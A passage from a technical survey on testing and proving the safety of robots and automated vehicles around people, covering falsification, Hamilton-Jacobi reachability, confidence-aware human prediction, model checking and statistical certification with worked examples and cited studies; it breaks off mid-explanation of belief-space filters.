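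A counterexample is sometimes easy to diagnose. Dreossi and colleagues found that a neural network missed traffic cones in front of an orange car, so an engineer could add pictures of that kind to the training data. Diagnosis is usually harder for controllers that plan or follow rules. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) say in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* that engineers can't easily adapt classical controllers directly from counterexamples, and give this as a reason to use controllers that learn.

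Sadigh automates part of the diagnosis for a related problem. When a planner finds no plan that satisfies all its constraints, an algorithm identifies the conflicting constraints and proposes the smallest change that would make a plan possible. In one simulation, a car waits in the middle of an intersection to turn left, and the light turns red before the oncoming traffic has passed. Sadigh doesn't let the algorithm change the traffic-light rules, so it proposes raising the car's maximum acceleration from 1 to 11.9 and its maximum speed from 1 to 2.42, in the simulation's units.

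With those limits the car can turn before the others arrive, but a real car may not be able to accelerate twelve times as hard. The proposal is like advice to brake at 7.1 m/s² in the pedestrian example. Designers who know which limits are physical and which are a matter of choice can prevent such proposals by marking the physical limits as fixed in the algorithm.

### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

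If a search starts with the car travelling at 10 m/s, 12 metres from the person as they step out, every controller fails because the car is already outside the safe set. A counterexample from that starting point can't be used to tell a good controller from a bad one.

The same collision is avoidable if the run starts 50 metres away and the controller itself brings the car to that point at 10 m/s, because the controller could have slowed the car earlier. Whether a failure is avoidable therefore depends on when the run starts, and also on what the person can do.

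*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a generated scene should be judged by whether the collision is attributable to the system under test. Generators that only maximise collisions are unreliable by that standard, because they mix collisions the system should have avoided with ones that no reasonable driving could have prevented.

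It is difficult, though, to decide which collisions are unavoidable. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an evaluation that excludes collisions with a pedestrian or vehicle that suddenly appears inside the car's safety zone, on the grounds that no driving system could avoid them. If the safety zone is the stopping distance, this rule excludes the collision at 12 metres, and with it the evidence that 10 m/s was too fast.

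Ghazal and colleagues use a more lenient rule. They look at the two seconds before the impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 10 m/s this comes to 9.2 metres, so the collision at 12 metres counts as avoidable even if the car can't swerve. The formula assumes harder braking than the example does and leaves out reaction time. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these values themselves and treat the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

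By this measure, about 60% of the collisions found were avoidable, a higher share than for either of the two comparison methods. The share was 39.8% in one setup and 80.3% in the other. The setups differed in how the tested car set its speed, which also determines whether the collision is avoidable in the pedestrian example.

Another approach is to restrict the adversary. Müller and colleagues test ships that must follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Several other ships can easily create a situation in which the tested ship must hold its course for one and give way to another, so it breaks a rule whatever it does. The researchers therefore use a single adversary and require it to obey the rules too.

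For small models with a finite number of states, Sadigh finds the moves with which the surroundings can force a violation whatever the controller does, and marks the states from which failure is unavoidable. A warning must reach the human driver some number of steps before any of these states, to leave time to respond. A designer needs the boundary of these states to know when the car must start to slow down, but a falsifier that only reports collisions does not provide it.

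### Patches that leave or create failures

Suppose an engineer sees the collision at 12 metres and lowers the car's speed to 8 m/s. The car now needs 10.4 metres to stop, so it passes the 12-metre test. But it covers only 8 metres in the second that the person needs to reach the path, so the failing range has moved from 10–15 metres to 8–10.4 metres.

At 9 metres, the original car would have passed in front of the person, but the slower car hits them at 3.7 m/s. The patch is still an improvement, because the failing range is less than half as long and the impacts are milder. However, it has created a new failure that repeating only the old test would not reveal.

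A different patch adds no new failures but leaves some existing ones. If the engineer cuts the reaction time to 0.2 seconds and keeps the speed at 10 m/s, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it still fails at distances between 10 and 12 metres.

Learned controllers have the same problem, and it is harder to foresee where the new failures will be. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports the results of giving a driving policy extra training on difficult scenes. On a fixed set of 658 such scenes, the training repaired 93 failures and caused 20 new ones, or about one for every five repaired. In scenes that involved only a collision, it repaired 32 and caused 6. The paper concludes that developers also need to check that a new version can still do what the old one could.

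A fix can also fall short on public roads. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 vehicles operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the vehicles could slow or stop for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then pass them. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in all the affected vehicles under a recall in November 2025, but the regulator said most of the incidents occurred after that month.

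St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The regulator has not yet determined whether the remedy was adequate. The later incidents may have a different cause from the earlier ones, and if Waymo's statement is right, the problem may since have become rarer.

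Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping every old counterexample and running a new search after each patch. In the pedestrian example, a few rounds would probably bring the speed close to 5 m/s. But each search can miss a failure, and the last failing range is the narrowest and hardest to find.

### People respond to the changed robot

So far the person's abilities have stayed the same while the car changed. But real people may behave differently around a car that drives at 5 m/s, and the patch would then undermine the assumption behind it. Suppose that they come to trust the car and wait 1.5 metres from its path instead of 2. Moving at 2 m/s, they can then reach the path in 0.75 seconds, and the highest safe speed falls to 2.5 m/s. If they wait only 1 metre away, no speed is safe.

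*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away more strongly as the car gets closer. The car predicts the pedestrian's path without accounting for this reaction. It then draws a safety region around the prediction, large enough to have contained 90% of the paths in earlier runs, and plans a route that stays outside it.

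At first the region is very large and the car keeps its distance. The pedestrian hardly reacts, so the recorded errors are small, which makes the next region smaller. The car then drives closer, the pedestrian moves aside more, and the prediction is less accurate. When the researchers recalculated the region after each round but ignored this effect, the share of paths inside it fell to near zero in the early rounds, against a target of 90%. They corrected this by assuming a limit on how much a change in the car's plan can alter the pedestrian's path, and enlarging the region accordingly.

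A person who leaves the predicted region doesn't necessarily get hit. In the same paper's second experiment, with small drones that had learned to avoid one another, no method led to collisions. The drones' behaviour changed little when the controller changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to handle larger changes.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this effect *endogenous distribution shift*, meaning that the robot's own new behaviour changes the data. In their simulation of two vehicles that react to each other, a safety region fitted only once, on data from before the controller changed, missed the other vehicle's position 0.3% of the time, when 15% was allowed. The vehicle was therefore too cautious and sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles that all used such regions, the miss rate rose to 40.4%, when 10% was allowed, and 2.3% of runs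 ended in a collision.

So the shift can make old data too pessimistic or too optimistic, and a designer may not know which in advance. Both papers use simulated agents whose reactions the researchers chose, and real pedestrians may adapt more slowly or in other ways.

How far this argument applies depends on which human behaviours a test covers. If the set of behaviours includes everything people are physically able to do, it still covers their habits after those habits change. But if designers have narrowed the set using data or a learned human model, it depends on how people behaved around an earlier robot. In that case, both the old counterexamples and the old tests that found none need checking again after a patch.

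### What falsification does well

Proof is not an easy alternative, though. The pedestrian example has an exact answer because a few numbers and basic physics describe it. For a car that steers with a neural network and a camera, nobody can write the failing range as a formula. Müller and colleagues point out that many falsification methods require no knowledge of a system's dynamics, and that such methods are sometimes preferable when the dynamics are known but too complex.

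Counterexamples are also concrete, unlike failed proofs. One run from 12 metres is enough to refute the claim that 10 m/s is safe next to someone who can walk at 2 m/s, and anyone with the same simulator can replay that run.

Finally, counterexamples make good training material. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from them without being told the right action, because it tries different actions and keeps those that earn more reward. This partly answers the objection that a counterexample doesn't show how to fix the failure. But the training runs have to start early enough for the agent to discover that it should have slowed down, for example from 50 metres rather than only from 12.

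*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) is an early demonstration. The researchers trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise controller, each to control a car's acceleration behind another car on a straight road. After 200,000 training steps without an adversary, a falsifier repeatedly searched for starting conditions and accelerations of the leading car that made the controlled car collide or drive backwards under the current policy. The policy then trained on the cases the falsifier had found.

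For comparison, the researchers trained some policies without an adversary and others against an adversary that was itself a reinforcement-learning agent. They trained ten policies of each kind, with different random seeds, and tested them on 28,037 scenarios from recorded German motorway traffic and 28,037 with random accelerations. The cars always started far enough apart for the one behind to be able to stop, which kept unavoidable collisions out of the results. The braking assistant collided in these shares of the tests:

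| Training | Recorded traffic | Random accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each adversary searches for. The learned adversary searches for situations in which the policy earns little reward, which need not be dangerous, while the falsifier keeps optimising until it finds dangerous ones. The cruise controller trained with the falsifier had no collisions in either set of tests.

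Cutting collisions on recorded traffic by a factor of about 300 is impressive, but the remaining 0.015% still means about four collisions in 28,037 scenarios. The researchers also left out scenarios chosen to make the trained policy fail, so the results cover ordinary and random driving but not the worst case. The braking assistant's reward includes nothing for making progress, so a car that never moved would have scored perfectly.

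Müller, Althoff and colleagues applied the idea to ships in 2025 and also measured progress. Their falsifier controls the other ship and searches for encounters in which the ship being trained breaks a rule. These encounters replace the oldest ones in a pool of training scenarios. The researchers trained ten policies with each of three search methods, and ten more on random scenarios only.

| | Random training | Training with a falsifier |
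|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules, in encounters where they apply | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Reaches its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

These figures come from 10,000 random test scenarios. The ships became better at following the rules but much worse at reaching their destinations. One likely reason is that every training scenario came from the falsifier, so the policies got little training on uneventful trips. Similarly, a car trained only with pedestrians who step into the road might learn to drive very slowly past every pedestrian.

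The researchers also tested the policies on 10,000 scenarios drawn from the falsifier's pools. Training with a falsifier raised rule-following in these scenarios from 35.9% to between 71.7% and 73.3%. The ships still broke the rules more than a quarter of the time, even though they had trained on encounters of this kind.

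## Proving safety against every behaviour in a set

Wang and colleagues made their braking assistant much safer by training it with a falsifier, but a few collisions remained. Ruling out all collisions requires a proof that covers every action the person might take, including those never tried in a search.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* can prove safety against every behaviour in a set for robots and people who move through continuous space. It treats the person as an opponent trying to cause a collision and computes the states from which the robot can still prevent one. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, derives the method from optimal control and game theory.

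### Working backwards from failure

Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin of state x. Let V_k(x) be the lowest margin that will occur over the next k steps if the robot does its best and the person does their worst. With no steps left, V_0(x) is just ℓ(x). For longer horizons,

V_k(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u_R of [ min over u_H of V_{k−1}(f(x, u_R, u_H)) ] }

For each robot action, the inner minimum finds the human action that leads to the worst next state. The maximum then picks the robot action whose worst case is least bad. The outer minimum keeps the current margin if that is lower, because violating the specification now means the run has failed, whatever happens later.

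A non-negative value proves safety for k steps. If V_k(x) ≥ 0, the current margin is non-negative and some robot action leads to a state with V_{k−1} ≥ 0 whatever the person does. The same argument applies in that state, and so on until no steps remain. The robot stays safe by choosing the maximising action at each step, so the calculation produces a controller as well as a proof. To verify an existing controller instead, an engineer can replace the maximum with the action that controller would take.

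If V_k(x) is negative, the person can respond to every robot action in a way that leads to a violation within k steps, so no controller could guarantee safety from that state. The sign of V therefore separates avoidable failures from unavoidable ones for the chosen set of human behaviours.

The order of play also matters, because the person in this game sees each robot action before responding, which gives them a small advantage. Bajcsy contrasts this with a much harsher game in which the robot must announce its whole plan in advance and can't adapt it. The δ-bounded search of Sadigh and colleagues also has this weakness.

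### A closing gap

Suppose a robot and a person face each other in a corridor with a gap of g cells between them, and the specification requires a gap of at least one cell. The margin is then g − 1. At each step the robot may stay or advance one cell, and the person may stay or approach by one cell. The robot's best action is to stay and the person's worst is to approach, so the gap shrinks by one cell per step:

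V_1(g) = min{ g − 1, V_0(g − 1) } = g − 2

V_2(g) = min{ g − 1, V_1(g − 1) } = g − 3

| Gap g | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gap must be at least 3 to guarantee safety for two steps. If the designers assume that the person stays still, the robot can preserve any gap by staying still too, so the value is g − 1 and a gap of 1 is enough. But if the robot relies on that assumption and closes the gap to 1, a single step by the person violates the specification.

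The proof for g = 3 covers only two steps, because the person can close the gap in three. A horizon of k steps requires a gap of at least k + 1, so no gap is large enough to be safe forever. If the robot can back away by one cell per step, it can match every approach, and any gap of at least 1 is safe as long as there is room behind the robot.

Working backwards also takes far fewer evaluations than checking every sequence of actions, because the method calculates the value of each gap once per step and then reuses it. With four combinations of actions at each step, ten steps have about a million sequences for every starting gap. Working backwards takes 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 evaluations for all 20 possible gaps.

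### Continuous motion

For a robot without an opponent, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation for an unlimited horizon. It has the same form as the one above, with a single function V on both sides and no minimum over human actions. In continuous time, with a person as opponent, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u_R of [ min over u_H of ∇V · f(x, u_R, u_H) ], ℓ(x) − V } = 0

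The gradient ∇V points in the direction that increases the value V fastest, and ∇V · f is the rate at which the motion changes V. The robot chooses the action that maximizes this rate, assuming the person responds in the way that makes it lowest. Rufus Isaacs worked out this principle in the 1950s for games in which one player chases another.

The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists what an engineer has to supply: the dynamics, the limits of the robot's motors or brakes, the states that count as failure, and bounds on what other agents can do. These inputs determine the function V. The sign of V shows whether a state is in the safe set, its size serves as a safety margin, and its gradient gives the best evasive action. Taking that action in each state is the robot's fallback policy, which a safety filter can apply when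 the state reaches the edge of the safe set. Researchers call the states outside the safe set the *backward reachable tube*.

### The cost of a grid

Computers usually solve this equation on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 101 points per variable, six variables need over 10^12 points, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) estimates that storing one number for each would take several terabytes. The lane-change example has eight variables, so it would need about 10^16 points and 87 petabytes of storage. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables.

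Two cars can be described with few enough numbers for the safety calculation to be feasible. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses five: two for the cars' relative position, one for their relative heading, and one for the speed of each. These are enough to tell whether the cars collide, but they don't include where the cars are on the road, so the calculation can't check whether an evasive manoeuvre would take the robot car off the road.

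Faster hardware helps up to a point. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a problem with four variables in 16 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics processor, using 31 grid points per variable. At that speed, a robot could repeat the calculation many times a second as conditions change. With 51 grid points per variable, the calculation took 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for most control loops. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

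A coarse grid also weakens the proof. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a test with a six-variable model of a small vehicle. Even on a reduced grid, the calculation took over 115 hours. The vehicle then crashed before completing three laps because the controller had to interpolate between grid points that were too far apart. The researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival method, but the problem is general. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact solution would need an infinitely fine grid.

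V ≥ 0 proves safety only if V is exact. When V is computed on a grid, engineers need either a bound on the numerical error or a threshold above zero. Neural networks can replace the grid for larger problems, but Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that the networks' errors can silently mark unsafe states as safe. They use counterexamples in training to make the errors more conservative.

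### When the worst case leaves nowhere to go

Bajcsy considers the worst-case assumption reasonable for wind acting on an aircraft but often too pessimistic for people, who rarely try to crash into robots. *Conservatism* is the performance lost by guarding against behaviour that people rarely or never show. In the corridor, a robot that must guarantee safety for ten steps has to stop advancing once the gap shrinks to 11 cells, even if the person is standing still and reading a notice.

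Planning is more conservative if the robot avoids every place the person could reach. In one comparison in Bajcsy's dissertation, a robot that planned this way had to leave the environment entirely. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is less conservative because it accounts for the robot's ability to react later, but a crowd can still leave the robot with no permitted way forward. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

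Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, tune a robot's caution to the situation. They treat the person as a pursuer, calculate V in advance, and limit how quickly V may fall while the robot moves. When the robot is close to a person and pointing towards them, V may lose only about a tenth of its surplus over a small threshold in one planning step. When the person is far away and off to the side, V may lose nearly all of that surplus. If the person is only far away or only off to the side, the limit lies in between. Even the most lenient limit keeps V above the threshold, so the robot still guards against a pursuer, and the method adjusts only the caution added to that worst case.

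To reduce conservatism further, designers have to shrink the set of human behaviours. They can use learned human models to choose which actions to drop, but these models are sometimes wrong, so the methods below have the robot check how much to trust its model as it watches the person.

### Measuring how well the model fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a noisily rational model like the one in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and add a factor β:

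P(u_H | x; β) is proportional to exp(β · Q(x, u_H))

Q(x, u_H) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action u_H now and act optimally afterwards. All actions are equally likely when β is zero, but when β is large, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the best action.

Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, whereas other researchers usually interpret it as the person's rationality. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their path looks irrational if the robot's model doesn't include the spill.

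The robot starts with a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. Each time it sees the person act, it updates these by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) is proportional to P(u_H | x; β) · b(β)

Suppose, for example, that walking straight on has a Q one unit higher than stepping aside, and that the robot considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, with initially equal probability. After the person has walked straight on for five steps, the robot assigns 97% probability to β = 10. One step aside then cuts this to 0.3%. Confidence builds up gradually but can collapse after one surprise, which is safer than the reverse. The actual system also gives less weight to older observations, so the robot can regain its confidence.

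When confidence is low, the predictions spread over a wider area and the robot keeps further away. It rejects any planned position where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Separately, a Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis of the robot's own physics, done in advance, guarantees a bound on how far the robot can stray from its planned path.

But the 1% limit applies to each moment separately. A plan with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although the total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues concede that their estimate is optimistic, but argue that the robot can replan before the danger becomes real. Still, the method doesn't establish that the risk of a whole trip is below 1%.

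They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation with a small four-rotor drone. For comparison, they ran the simulation with β fixed at 0.05 or at 10.

- When the robot knew where the person was going, all three versions did about equally well.
- When the person avoided a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version generally kept a greater distance than either fixed version *and* arrived sooner.
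- When the person walked to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

The constantly cautious version was not the safest one around the spill. But the people were recorded without the drone present, so the results leave out any effect it would have had on them.

Slow computation limited early versions of this approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which represents the prediction with 8,192 simulated walkers and updates them in parallel on a graphics processor. It makes about 125 predictions per second for one person. The team tested it with a real robot and up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres.

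The robot was at first too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone the camera detected as stationary would not move fast. That seems reasonable in a shop, but in the earlier example, the pedestrian who steps into the road is also stationary at first. The researchers saw near misses during the experiments, which they attribute to errors in tracking and in the human model. They propose adding reachability-based methods to make the robot safer.

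### Leaders and followers

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. That assumption may well be wrong when an automated car joins a roundabout, since the other driver may slow down to let it in. If its model leaves this reaction out, the robot will either predict badly or lose confidence in its predictions and go back to guarding against everything the driver might do.

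Tian and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a game with two possible roles. A human *follower* responds to the robot's plan, as in the planner of Sadigh and colleagues. A human *leader* acts first and expects the robot to adapt. The robot estimates the driver's role and β together from the last two seconds of driving, and narrows the human behaviour set in four steps:

1. Generate possible paths for the other driver over the next two seconds.
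2. Discard every path whose probability is 0.001 or less.
3. Find the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate anywhere in the remaining paths.
4. Look up the safe set for those limits in a collection calculated beforehand.

If the driver seems to be yielding, the predicted behaviours no longer include hard acceleration, and the safe set grows. If the driver matches neither role, β falls, nearly all paths become about equally likely, and the limits on the driver's predicted behaviour widen again.

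In simulation, the researchers compared this with a filter that guards against everything the other car can physically do. They ran 20 encounters for each combination of driver and scenario. The table shows how often the filter overrode the planner, first with the full set and then with the narrowed one.

| Simulated driver | Joining a roundabout | Changing lanes on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 → 4.7 | 28.3 → 9.2 |
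| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 → 7.3 | 43.2 → 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 → 41.7 | 64.8 → 62.3 |

Tian and colleagues define these figures as numbers of time steps but discuss them as percentages. Either way, the filter intervened far less with drivers who followed the model. With the drivers in the top row, the robot's reward rose by 28% at the roundabout and 24% on the highway, but it hardly rose with distracted drivers. Neither filter allowed a collision, though 20 encounters without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

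Both parts of the model were necessary. Without β, the robot always relied on the game and collided with distracted drivers in 25% of the roundabout encounters. When the researchers kept β but removed the game, the robot had no collisions, but the filter intervened about as often as with the full set.

Switching to a larger behaviour set helps only if the robot does it early enough. Suppose the robot in the corridor predicts that the person will stay still and advances to a gap of 1. If the person then starts walking, the robot's confidence in that prediction falls and it returns to the full set, which requires a gap of 3 for two steps. The robot is already outside the safe set.

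Bajcsy calculates the shortest time in which a robot could notice that someone is behaving outside its model. In a simulated bookshop, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At a typical walking speed of 1.42 m/s, a person covers 1.3 to 3.9 metres in that time. Belief-space safety filters account for this delay by treating the robot's changing beliefs as part of the state.

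### Checking every step of a shared task

A bound on speed and turning rate describes how a person can move but not what they are trying to do. For a worker who assembles parts alongside a robot arm, a forgotten step can matter more than walking speed. *Model checking* suits such cases. An engineer describes the task as a finite set of states, and a program examines every state that the worker and robot can reach.

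Suppose a worker reaches under an arm to tighten a screw, withdraws their hand and presses a button, after which the arm moves. The specification is that the arm never moves while the hand is underneath. The task has 16 possible states, defined by four yes-or-no facts: whether the hand is underneath, the screw is tight, the button is down and the arm is moving. If the worker always follows the procedure, none of the reachable states violates the specification. If the modelled worker can also press the button before withdrawing their hand, the checker finds a three-step violation in which the worker reaches in, the worker presses the button and the arm moves.

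The engineer might then add a sensor that blocks the arm while the hand is underneath. With the sensor in the model, the checker finds no violation even if the worker makes mistakes. But the model contains no distances. "Hand not underneath" could mean two centimetres or two metres away, so the model can't show whether the arm could stop in time if the hand went back in.

Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2016) apply this approach to industrial robots in *SAFER-HRC*. They describe the worker, the robot and the workspace in a temporal logic, and a checker searches for any run up to a chosen length that leads to a hazard. Later versions of the method add explicit models of human error, such as leaving out or repeating a step. The checker covers every combination of the modelled errors up to that length. It can't find hazards that depend on errors missing from the model, or hazards that take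 longer to develop.

*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) includes people's physical condition in its models. The simulated people tire as they walk and recover as they rest, and also vary at random. Because fatigue changes continuously, the models combine a finite number of activities with equations for what happens during each one. The checker runs many random simulations to estimate the probability that the robot completes its mission. The result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, and it assumes that people tire as the equations predict.

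### What a proof leaves open

The most obvious gap in such a proof is that it does not cover people who behave outside the assumed set. In the simulations of Hu and colleagues, people walk at a constant 0.8 m/s, while Lu and colleagues take 1.42 m/s as typical. A proof based on the lower speed would not cover a pedestrian walking at the typical speed.

Calculations in relative coordinates usually cover one robot and one person at a time, and proofs for each person separately may not guarantee safety from several people together. In the corridor, a robot can back away from a person in front of it or move forwards to avoid a person behind it, so it is safe from either one alone. With both people there, it has nowhere to go, even though the proof for each of them is correct.

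A proof can also fail because the robot or its surroundings differ from the model. Rain lengthens a car's stopping distance, so a safe set calculated for a dry road is too large for a wet one. Weekly and Bayen suggest recalculating the safe set from the current friction, which works only if the car can measure friction before it needs to brake hard. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot always knows the exact position and speed of both cars. They also look only two seconds ahead, but a car braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s takes three seconds to stop, so their safe set may include states from which a collision in the third second is unavoidable.

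The specification may be wrong even if everything else is correct. The quadcopter example in Fisac and colleagues' work defines a collision as the drone entering a 30-centimetre square centred on the person. Many adults' shoulders are wider than that. The planner adds an allowance for tracking error, but a drone 20 centimetres to the side of someone's centre would satisfy the specification while touching them.

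A failed proof does not always indicate a real danger. Tian and colleagues took 200 encounters between pairs of cars from recorded traffic, treated one car in each pair as the robot, and counted how often it entered the unsafe set. It entered their narrowed set far less often than the full one. The recorded drivers still entered the unsafe set when it was calculated from the most extreme acceleration and turning that the other driver actually used in the next two seconds, which no robot could know in advance.

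The researchers give two reasons for these remaining alarms. Their method lets the other driver take the most extreme action at any moment, even if the real driver took it only briefly. It also assumes that the driver uses those actions to cause a crash. Human drivers routinely rely on one another not to cause crashes, and a robot that can't do the same will have trouble merging into the same traffic.

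## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A grid can't store the value function V for more than about six variables, so engineers often train a neural network to approximate it. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) does this for three cars that must avoid one another, a problem with nine variables. It uses DeepReach, a program that trains a network until its output nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

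The network can mistakenly mark unsafe states as safe, and a safety filter would then let the planner enter them. The fallback policy comes from the same network, so it may also steer the wrong way. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, warns that the learned value of a state may differ from the margin that the learned policy achieves from there. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, expect larger errors in states that the training data covers poorly.

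A learned filter therefore needs a separate check. Engineers can simulate it many times and bound how often it fails. This bound is weaker than a proof that covers every human behaviour in a set, because it allows some failures and has a small probability of being wrong.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a robot has predicted the paths of 99 pedestrians, and engineers have recorded the largest error on each path. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.6 metres. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, the largest error on their path is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at most 0.6 metres. The robot can therefore keep an extra 0.6 metres away from the predicted path.

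With N past errors sorted from smallest to largest and a tolerated miss rate α, the bound is the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The bound holds even for a bad predictor, though it will be larger. But the old and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians that the engineers might have recorded. One set may contain unusually few large errors, and its bound might then hold for only 85% of new pedestrians. A claim about one filter therefore needs a second probability, the chance that the test sample was misleading.

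### Counting failures in random runs

Lin and Bansal draw N starting states independently from the learned safe set, simulate the learned policy from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then find a failure rate ε and a small number β for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and this β is unrelated to the β in the models of human behaviour above. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if each run fails with probability ε. If the true failure rate were higher than ε, the probability of seeing so few failures would be below β. The engineers can therefore state, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure rate is at most ε.

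If no run fails, the condition simplifies to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For 20,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵, this gives

ε = 1 − (10⁻⁵)^(1/20,000) ≈ 0.06%

So after 20,000 runs without a failure, about one run in 1,700 could still fail. The same formula gives the 14% mentioned earlier for the 20 collision-free encounters in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.999% takes less than four times as many runs, while showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. Engineers would need about 11.5 million runs without a failure to show at 99.999% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails.

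In their three-car problem, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, which certifies the set as at least 99.979% safe at 90% confidence. Their earlier method could only certify sets in which no sampled run failed. Allowing some failures enlarged the certified set by about 45% and lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. The learned policy controls all three cars, so this test doesn't include a person.

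### Why runs from a search don't count

The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw from the distribution the claim is about. A falsifier violates this assumption because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If it finds 500 failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate may be far below 50%, because the runs were chosen to find failures.

A falsifier that finds nothing may provide no better evidence than random runs, because most of its runs may have been small variations of one near miss, as with the language model that Ghazal and colleagues had to redirect. A thousand almost identical runs provide little more information than one.

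The earlier example of a person beside the road shows how large the mistake can be. At 6 m/s, the failing range of 6 to 6.6 metres falls between whole metres, so a tester who repeats the whole-metre distances from 1 to 50 could complete 20,000 runs without a collision. The formula would then give a failure rate of at most 0.06%. But if the real distances are spread evenly between 0 and 50 metres, the true rate is 1.2%, and 20,000 random runs would include about 240 collisions.

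For a similar reason, engineers can't certify a filter with the runs they used to repair it, so they need a fresh sample after each change. They can compare several candidate safe sets on one sample if they fixed the candidates before drawing it. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one of the certificates is wrong is at most 100β, which is one reason to choose a very small β.

### Filtering with the robot's beliefs

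Hu uses this bound to certify a filter for a car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, heading for any of nine points along the roadside. Hu calls these unknowns the person's *hidden type*. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule as it tracks the person's movement.

A filter that ignores these beliefs has to guard against a Segway at 8 m/s even if the person is clearly walking. A *belief-space safety filter* guards only against the types whose probability, according to the car's beliefs, is at or above a threshold. For the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider, the threshold is 0.2.

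Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that the person is a pedestrian and a 50% probability that they are riding a Segway, and each observation of their slow pace is three times as likely if they are a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway rider falls to 25% after one observation and 10% after two. The filter then stops guarding against speeds that only a Segway can reach.

The filter also takes into account what the car will learn later. Its value function depends on a state z that contains both the physical state x and the beliefs:

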